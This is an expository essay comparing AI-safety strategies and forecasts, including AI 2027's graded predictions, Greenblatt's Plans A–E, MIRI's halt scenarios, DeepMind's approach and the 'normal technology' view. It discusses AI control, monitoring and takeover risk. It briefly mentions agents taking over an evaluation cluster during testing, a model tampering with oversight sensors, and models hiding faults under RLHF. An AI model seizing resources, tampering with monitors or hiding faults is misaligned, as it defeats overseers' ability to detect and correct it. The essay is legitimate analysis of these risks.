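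The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strategy called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI research also becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and rival countries deter each other by being able to destroy each other's computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, has also written separate plans of his own.

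Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario and contributed some text to the second, explains the difference in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In Plan A, the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else follows their own incentives and tries to thwart it when that benefits them. The plan isn't refuted if the real United States acts differently, so critics have to ask whether each step would work if the government took it, and whether the result would be good.

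### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses scenario writing to test proposals. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. Being unable to write one is a serious warning sign, but writing one isn't enough to show that the proposal is good. The group compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint. A client should see the blueprint before awarding the contract, but a blueprint alone doesn't earn the firm the job.

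The group's own proposal for a pause shows how the test works. In its second scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to stop development before either had a superhuman coder. Fear of losing control of AI would explain why both governments stop, but a scenario, unlike an abstract proposal, also has to cover the months afterwards. The group recommends asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best. Two countries that had been racing would probably look for ways out of the deal, and each would have reason to continue in secret. A robust agreement would therefore need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist.

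The writers added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They kept the pause after the test, but it now depended on research that had to start well before the negotiations, so the group changed its policy priorities.

Readers continued to scrutinise the plan in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One objected that controls on data centres would fail if somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict new knowledge to vetted researchers and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and either could secretly run it. The first reader answered that the restrictions were mainly meant to delay the discovery, and that it would be very bad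 news even if only two governments had the algorithm. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter controls if there was enough political will, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The test can give different results for people with different threat models. Suppose a company is speeding up its research with an AI that may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making AI developers liable for harm does little to change what the company does next. But someone who mainly fears misuse can write a plausible scenario in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies more careful. The group accepts this, and also that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. Supporters of such a policy can look for a scenario in which it makes the difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how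 much they had to distort their usual expectations to reach it.

One commenter doubted the equilibrium question itself, because leaders such as President Trump sometimes act on whim or ego instead of national interest. Most of the evidence that scrutiny improves plans also comes from the group that invented the method. Still, the verification example shows that scrutiny can expose a missing step, and the group considers even a one-page scenario better than none.

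### How AI 2027 compares with events

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judged that it could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so his judgment wasn't independent. Kokotajlo has acknowledged at least one error, in that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

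The first checks on the new scenario covered only a few months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. Its author admitted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is harsher, and estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's valuation was also behind schedule, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions looked right, including the early unreliability of AI agents and the growing independence of coding agents. One exception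 was the gap between the leading American companies, which was at most two months instead of the predicted three to nine.

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. An outside critic argued that the most important quantity was how much AI speeds up AI research, and that this was increasing at only 17% of the predicted pace. The authors replied that they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, and that it was growing at roughly the rate they expected from that lower starting point.

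By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace. The early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, and the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the predicted six. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were not secure against their own AI agents. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though the group suspected it had chosen a poor survey to measure that attention.

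The group also uses these grades to forecast. It writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks that events are roughly following it, and then stretches or compresses the remaining timeline to match the observed pace. The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 (months 32 to 51). At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

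This calculation assumes that a single speed applies to the whole scenario. It can't represent an event that never happens, such as the Chinese merger, and it uses ordinary progress to predict when an extraordinary acceleration will happen. One reader argued that the scenario is two stories, steady improvement until early 2027 and then a huge discontinuity, and that success in predicting the first does not support the second. Lifland expects evidence about the discontinuity to appear in advance, but thinks it will need careful interpretation.

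Some of that evidence appeared in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This put the acceleration, which had received the worst grade in February, five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, this is the most important success so far for the scenario's account of how AI research speeds up. Faster research doesn't settle whether society will change as quickly. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the risk expert Malcolm Murray had argued in January that real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

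### How the timelines changed

The group lengthened its timelines before it shortened them. In December 2025 it released a new model that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the 2025 scenario. The AI Futures Project attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the five years broke down as follows:

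- About two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding. The old model ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from revised estimates of other inputs.

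The authors then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Their median dates for an Automated Coder moved steadily closer over the next eight months.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |

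The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also gives 80% ranges. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. So two people who share a model and most of their evidence can still differ greatly about how long AI might take.

One of the August methods assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

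The result is sensitive to the starting value, which is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

The more elaborate model failed its next test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate of the speedup. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less trust than its precision suggests, because it comes from the unlikely tail of a model whose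 forecast had just been badly wrong.

The largest correction in December had reduced the expected effect of AI on research before full automation of coding, and the model then underestimated that effect. The correction may still have been sound, since removing one error can make a forecast worse if another error had been cancelling it out. The recommended planning horizon changed by years within twelve months, which makes it hard to choose a research direction. A two-year project begun in January 2026 looked safe on Lifland's median forecast, but by November Lifland expected superhuman AI researchers before the project was finished.

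### Objections to scenarios

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, but often makes it feel more probable. If a scenario needs ten developments, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people tend to rate easily imagined events as more likely. It recommends footnotes and supplements that show which parts are uncertain, and argues that abstract plans hide even more confusion. This remedy has had limited success, as Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to their scenario in November 2025 explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

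A single scenario can also hide the alternatives. Scenario planners start from several futures and look for strategies that work across them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this approach because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science combined six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. It left out any intervention by the British government so that officials could test policies against them. Several short scenarios show more of the range of possible futures, but they are less likely than one long scenario to reveal that a particular plan needs technology nobody has built.

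The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, both predictions and recommendations, and notes that nobody has worked through the rival plans publicly in comparable depth. It comes with shorter sketches of other plans. One of these is Plan S, a much longer halt, which one author thinks might be even better than Plan A. But that author admits that the sketches have less detail and end ambiguously, so readers can't yet compare the plans on equal terms.

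Authors can also choose events that favour their own view. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the reviewer thought Plan A read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. But the plan assumes American political will and then shows what it could achieve, so it provides little evidence that such will can be created.

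Forecasts can have the same bias. Some critics of the 2025 scenario said that its model merely put the authors' beliefs into mathematical form and would not convince anyone who rejected the arguments for an early intelligence explosion. The authors reply that they aimed at no particular ending and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. Wargames also help, because each player pursues one actor's interests and can disrupt the expected course of events. In August, the AI Futures Project conceded that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen those of the simplified model. Because they publish the inputs, critics can change them and see how much the forecast dates move.

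## How a strategic model yields a list of research problems

Researchers can turn a strategic model into an agenda by working backwards. They start from an outcome they want, ask what would have to be true just before it, and keep asking until they reach a step somebody could start now. Any step nobody yet knows how to carry out is a candidate research problem.

An international halt to frontier AI development, for example, will last only if each government can tell whether the others are complying. That requires monitoring the large collections of chips on which companies train AI. Monitoring works only if dangerous systems need a lot of chips, so researchers have to estimate how much computing power such systems require and how that amount is changing. They could start on this estimate today. If a few hundred chips were enough, monitoring would probably fail and the halt would need another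 basis.

Working backwards produces a list of problems but does not rank them. A problem can be essential to an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. Some researchers therefore start from the situation they expect to face, rather than the best outcome, and ask what would help there.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is for safety. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans, each suited to a different level of political will.

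| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety during the lead |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way |
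| D | Very little support inside the company | A small team with limited computing power | Get useful research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost none | Almost nothing | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Although Plan A is far safer than the others, Greenblatt concludes that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D.

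Stein-Perlman's weighting of scenarios shows why. Work that helps only under Plan A can remove at most the 7 points of risk that remain there. If Plan A had a 10% chance of happening, even perfect work would lower overall risk by only 0.7 points. If Plans C and D together had a 50% chance, work that cut the risk under each by 5 points would lower overall risk by 2.5 points. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how work aimed at a safer plan can reduce overall risk less. Plan E has much more risk to remove, but hardly anyone in that situation would use a safety method, so political will has to come first.

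The calculation is different for work that makes Plan A more likely. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from E to A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, because the risk is 75% under E and 7% under A. A campaign that moved four points would reduce risk slightly more than the technical work in the example. Most campaigns would probably move the world by one step, such as from D to C, and reduce risk less. The preference for C and D therefore depends on a belief that political will is hard to change.

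The plans also require different research. Ten years might be long enough to develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems come to have goals. In two to nine months, a company can only use methods that are nearly ready and work on its current models. Under Plan D, a small team also has to be able to run those methods. Greenblatt stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff, so a researcher who accepts his argument has reason to work at a company or build tools that its staff can use directly.

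In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the safety community had paid too much attention to overly optimistic worlds, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones. He has still worked on the optimistic case in *AI 2040*. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he came second out of 413 entries for the accuracy of AI forecasts in 2025. But nobody can score a takeover probability in the same way, because a takeover would happen at most once.

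In May 2026, Greenblatt listed the technical projects that most deserved a big push. One was to train misaligned models on purpose, so that researchers can study how misalignment arises and spreads. Another was to implement monitoring and other safeguards for AI agents. Greenblatt also wanted better ways to read reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and public ratings that would push companies to fix everyday faults such as sloppy work. The rest concerned the handover to AI systems, and included making AI better at conceptual work and designing tests of whether people could safely defer to it.

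Most of these projects make sense for someone who expects to have months rather than years. Such a person needs safeguards that work even on an untrustworthy model, and needs AI to do much of the remaining research. A reader objected that if this account of how AI will be made safe is wrong, the list may mainly serve to justify making AI more capable. Greenblatt partly agreed. He thought the net effect on capabilities would be small, but accepted that some of the work could shorten timelines and turn out to have no value.

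### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) works backwards from a halt in AI development. The report, written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole. Barnett and Scher believe that alignment may take decades of dedicated research and that AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. If both beliefs are right, a lead of a few months would not give a company nearly enough time to solve alignment.

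Barnett and Scher accept that governments aren't yet willing to stop, so their first aim is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI projects everywhere if governments decide to. A government could support building it without believing AI is likely to cause extinction, since its monitoring would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology.

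The report compares this path with three others and rates the dangers of each. Lock-in here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
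| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario. The low ratings for a halt also depend on countries managing to carry it out. Barnett and Scher list this difficulty as a drawback and add that a halt is not a complete strategy, because people must still decide how to resume development.

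Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages and look for the open questions in each. In an emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer, governments need a response plan. A short pause of months or years then buys time to prepare something more durable. A long moratorium requires lasting controls on specialised chips and ways of checking that known computing power isn't being used for forbidden purposes. Above all, the Off Switch needs a detailed design. They point out that until it has one, people who want to build it have no concrete goal from which to work out nearer-term aims.

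The report contains about 400 research questions, and not all of them aim to help bring about a halt. Barnett and Scher consider a US National Project reckless but likely enough to be worth making less dangerous. They ask how such a project could recognise that its strategy had become too risky, and which safety research it should give to AI systems once they can do it. For the Light-Touch scenario, they ask how companies could protect their models and research secrets from foreign states.

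The team labels questions that are still too vague to become projects, questions that are premature, and questions that suit only government staff or AI developers. It also marks the most important questions, and these and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects. Four of the most important questions are relevant to every scenario: how much computing power frontier systems need, how capable models are becoming, how large the American lead is, and how to build a common understanding of the risks. A researcher could work on any of these four without first deciding which scenario is most likely.

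Greenblatt and MIRI's team agree that a long period of international restraint would be much safer than a race. They disagree about what a short lead can achieve. If a few months of intense work, much of it by AI, can reduce the risk substantially, Plans C and D are worth a lot of preparation. If alignment needs decades, those months achieve little, and almost all the value comes from making a halt possible.

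*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) found the same sensitivity when comparing three strategies. Cooperation between countries did best with longer timelines and easier alignment. Seeking a strategic advantage over rivals became more viable with shorter timelines or moderately difficult alignment, especially if cooperation looked unlikely. A global moratorium might become necessary if alignment was very hard or timelines were extremely short, but it was the least viable of the three.

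A halt could also give dangerous power to whoever enforces it. Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty with the same obligations for every country would be harder to abuse than control by one state that won the race. They admit that precedents are weak. For example, the Montreal Protocol phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, but AI is likely to bring far larger economic and military benefits before countries would have to stop.

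### Objectives that suit several visions

Policy researchers who don't want to commit to one scenario can use *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It compares nine strategic visions, which are much like theories of victory. The visions differ in how far governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how rival states relate to one another. The paper rates each vision for feasibility and for its effect on the risks of AI takeover, war and the concentration of power in a small group.

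In their method, a person first takes a view on uncertain facts, such as the pace of AI progress and how much AI will change the balance of power between states. Those views favour some visions over others, and the favoured visions determine which policy objectives are worth pursuing. Two people who disagree about an objective can trace the dispute back to a fact they might be able to investigate.

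Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all the visions, but a larger American lead over China is less valuable in visions where the goal is to preserve an international balance of power. On this view, someone unsure about the future should prefer research on security to research on extending the lead.

Stronger security looks good in almost every vision of AI development, but too much of it could do harm in MIRI's Threat of Sabotage scenario. According to Barnett and Scher, that scenario requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Perfect security would remove the threat of sabotage that keeps progress slow.

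### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's agenda also runs forwards, from beliefs about how AI will develop. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, faced a choice between methods that might offer strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, and rougher experimental methods that would be ready sooner. They based the choice largely on four assumptions:

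- **AI progress won't stop at human level.** People will struggle to supervise systems much more capable than themselves, so AI has to help with the supervision.
- **Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.** Developers may need to apply safety measures at short notice, so the agenda concentrates on measures that fit easily into today's training process.
- **AI may accelerate AI research in a runaway loop.** People would then have little time to notice and fix new problems, and AI might have to take on more of the safety work.
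- **Capabilities won't make large jumps without large increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort.** Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and postpone problems that only far more capable systems would raise.

The assumption about jumps excludes a single step from something like a chatbot to a system that makes all human work obsolete. Shah and colleagues think such a step would very probably bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. The assumption does not limit the speed of progress in calendar time, so capabilities could still rise very quickly if AI multiplied the research effort in a few weeks.

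"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves new dangers from superintelligence for later. It also sets aside harms that AI causes by mistake, because ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. It excludes harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems too, because a developer can do little about those alone. A researcher who mainly fears a race between states will therefore find little in it to work on.

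The two remaining subjects are misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers test models for dangerous capabilities and, if they find any, restrict access to the model and guard it against theft. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to pursue the intended goals, using AI to make human oversight more effective. The second is to assume the model may be working against the company, and so limit what it can reach and monitor what it does. This approach can also help prepare AI for safety research, but that isn't its main aim, as it is for Greenblatt's preparations for C and D.

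*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 forum post, rates this as the best plan its author knew of from a leading AI company, then lists eight conditions the plan depends on. For example, Google must be able to recognise which level of capability is dangerous. It must also devote enough computing power to alignment even when other uses would be more profitable, and an AI capable of solving alignment must not already threaten humanity. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

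The calculation makes the plan look worse than it is. As with Carlsmith's premises, splitting the conditions more finely would lower the figure. Researchers might also discover that a condition was false in time to change course, which is why the assumption about jumps matters so much. Shah rejects the idea that researchers need a complete plan.

The post proposes combining actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can work where another fails. Google's second line of defence already does this, since it is meant for cases where training has failed. The author considers the MIRI team's report the broadest plan yet published, and thinks a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But one unlikely condition can reduce a plan's chance of success more than eight likely ones. If governments had only a 20% chance of agreeing to a halt, it would be less likely to succeed than the eight-condition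 plan, which has a 43% chance. The author concedes that the joint probability matters more than the number of conditions.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, arrive at a different agenda because they have a different model of how technology changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too.

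Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They conclude that people have many chances to shape the results and should worry less about how quickly capabilities improve.

A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so training a model to refuse harmful requests will never reliably prevent misuse. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into such defences, which they expect to help against misaligned AI as well.

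Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar evidence about AI. They propose research on how criminals and other attackers use it, since existing databases of incidents rely on news reports. They also recommend systematic monitoring of how AI is used and where it fails, and joint studies by researchers who disagree about the risks.

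This approach rules out arithmetic like Greenblatt's. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither comparable past cases nor a precise model, so any probability assigned to it is only a personal judgement. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view is mistaken.

They choose resilience as their strategy, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Much of it passes their test, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their support for openly available models and many competing regulators does not. They favour both because concentrated control creates single points of failure, but they acknowledge that both would make a superintelligence harder to contain. MIRI's team wants to restrict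 access to dangerous AI for the opposite reason. The two models lead to incompatible policies on this point, and no compromise satisfies both.

Slow adoption is weaker protection against misuse than against sudden unemployment, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where their case for resilience depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They note that open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions can provide little time to prepare. Governments could use that time to pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence, because they think biological weapons are much easier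 to make than to defend against. Research that measured the balance between attack and defence for particular weapons would help to decide between the two agendas.

Resilience also needs political will. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected it partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. A researcher who expects governments to remain slow and divided can't assume they will build the defences.

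Events in 2026 have raised some doubts about the model. The agents that took over OpenAI's evaluation cluster did so during testing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) claims only that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* cited early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which is a substantial acceleration but not yet a discontinuity.

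### What would change each agenda

Narayanan has named the development that would limit his framework. For each of the other agendas, the finding in the last column follows from the assumption the agenda depends on most.

| Model | Key assumption | Favoured research | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Political will stays low, but a few months of safety work can still reduce the risk | Safeguards that companies can use soon, and preparation for handing research to AI | The United States and China agree to a long slowdown, or alignment proves impossible to advance in months |
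| Barnett and Scher | Alignment may take decades, and governments can enforce a halt | Design of an Off Switch, monitoring of chips, emergency plans | A reliable way to confirm that very capable AI has the intended goals, or proof that dangerous AI needs few chips |
| Delaney and colleagues | No single vision is certain enough to plan around | Objectives that suit nearly every vision, such as cybersecurity | Strong evidence on the main uncertainties that leaves only one workable vision |
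| Shah and colleagues | Capabilities don't jump without large increases in inputs | AI-assisted oversight, monitoring and tests on current models | A large jump in capability after a small increase in inputs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Risks arise at deployment, and adoption is slow | Defences outside the model, studies of real misuse, monitoring of failures | A discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI |

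## How a narrow view of a research problem misleads

A research project can meet its goals and still do little good, or even some harm. The researcher sees experiments, results and the reactions of colleagues, but has a much harder time seeing who will use the results, what they will do with them, and what would have happened without the project.

### The pull towards tractable work

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the AI safety theorist John Wentworth says that most researchers in the field work where progress is easy instead of on the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth takes this behavior as given and tries to explain how it came about.

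The main explanation is selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure how much his work improves humanity's chances.

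This can happen even if no funder prefers easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and funders renew the grants that have produced visible results. If 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one get such results in each round, after two rounds one person is left on the hard problem and 64 are left on the easy one. The easy problem's popularity is therefore no evidence that it is the right one to work on, though Wentworth acknowledges that it may be.

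AI companies also select among views on safety. Wentworth describes a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views could barely justify racing. (The names point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano.) Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than Paul's own.

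Individual habits add to the effect. In another example, Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody would detect a failure or learn from it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Later she may tell herself that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth considers this a rationalisation, but it is also close to the deliberate strategy of Greenblatt and of Google DeepMind, so Carol can't tell from the thought alone whether it is an excuse.

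Many researchers disagreed with Wentworth. One replied that Alice may have given up too soon. The theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge show that these methods could fail in the worst case, but a combination of imperfect methods could still work.

Another commenter compared alignment with the history of language models. Critics used to say that neural networks learned only surface patterns, and when GPT-2 appeared, it was unclear whether its stories were a step towards general intelligence or just an amusement. The commenter thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, might be in a similar position. Wentworth largely agreed, and said that with about ten times as much time the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems, so the disagreement over interpretability is partly about timelines.

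Tractable work also builds skill. Christiano argues, roughly, that people need the knowledge and experience they gain from aligning today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Such work has also produced usable tools, including methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning and safeguards designed to work even if the model is untrustworthy. One defender of this research thought these tools could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, though perhaps no one would know in advance that they would be enough.

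Researchers can also spend too long on hard problems. One commenter guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with fruitless agendas as by choosing easy ones, and noted that many of the leading agendas of 2018 had made little progress. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Christiano listed 27 points about Yudkowsky's account of them, many of which were disagreements.

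Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who are more likely to see a way into the hard problems, instead of undergraduates from university clubs. A commenter with figures from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates. Better recruits would also face the same pressure from short grants. One junior researcher had stopped chasing publications, but would have stopped sooner if such grants had not required visible progress. This supports Wentworth's account of selection, regardless of the merits of the work selected.

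### Help that speeds up deployment

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, argued in November 2025 that some successful safety research makes the outcome worse. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers recognise it and would want it solved before deployment. Illegible problems are ones they overlook or don't understand. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

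Suppose a company will wait to release a dangerous system until researchers solve a legible problem, which will take six years. An illegible problem will take five, so both will be solved by the release. If an extra team helps solve the legible problem in four years, the company will release the system a year before the illegible one is solved. A team that looks only at the problem it worked on will miss the harm caused by the earlier release.

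Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Dai also concludes that working on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it, so researchers should be ready to move on.

Both conclusions depend on leaders waiting, which many commenters doubted they would do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push developers into releasing a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought leaders already understood the alignment problem but believed they would lose too much by waiting. Anthropic's more recent conduct also supports their doubt, since the company sped up in 2026 while its chief executive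 was calling for a slowdown.

The extra team does help if leaders don't wait and competition makes the company release its system after four years whatever happens. The illegible problem is unsolved with or without the extra team, but the team has at least dealt with the legible one. Dai's positive advice is also somewhat weaker in this case, because leaders who ignore a danger they understand may well ignore one that somebody has just explained to them.

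Research that makes AI systems more reliable probably both brings their deployment forward and makes it safer, as an exchange between Christiano and the researcher Andrew Critch illustrates. Critch thought reliability largely determines when companies deploy a technology, so research that improves it mostly brings the date forward. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to ten, and the system now has five for reliability and four for speed. Without further safety research, the company waits until speed reaches five. If research raises reliability to seven, the company releases a more reliable system earlier. Whether that is good overall depends on how valuable the extra time before release would have been.

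Other objections apply whether or not leaders wait. One commenter worried less about timing than about methods that solve a legible problem but make an illegible one worse. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The worry is plausible because raters can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may learn to hide its faults. The commenter also distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do good things because others will respond badly. Dai answered that people who advance AI capabilities could use the same defense.

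### Who uses a result

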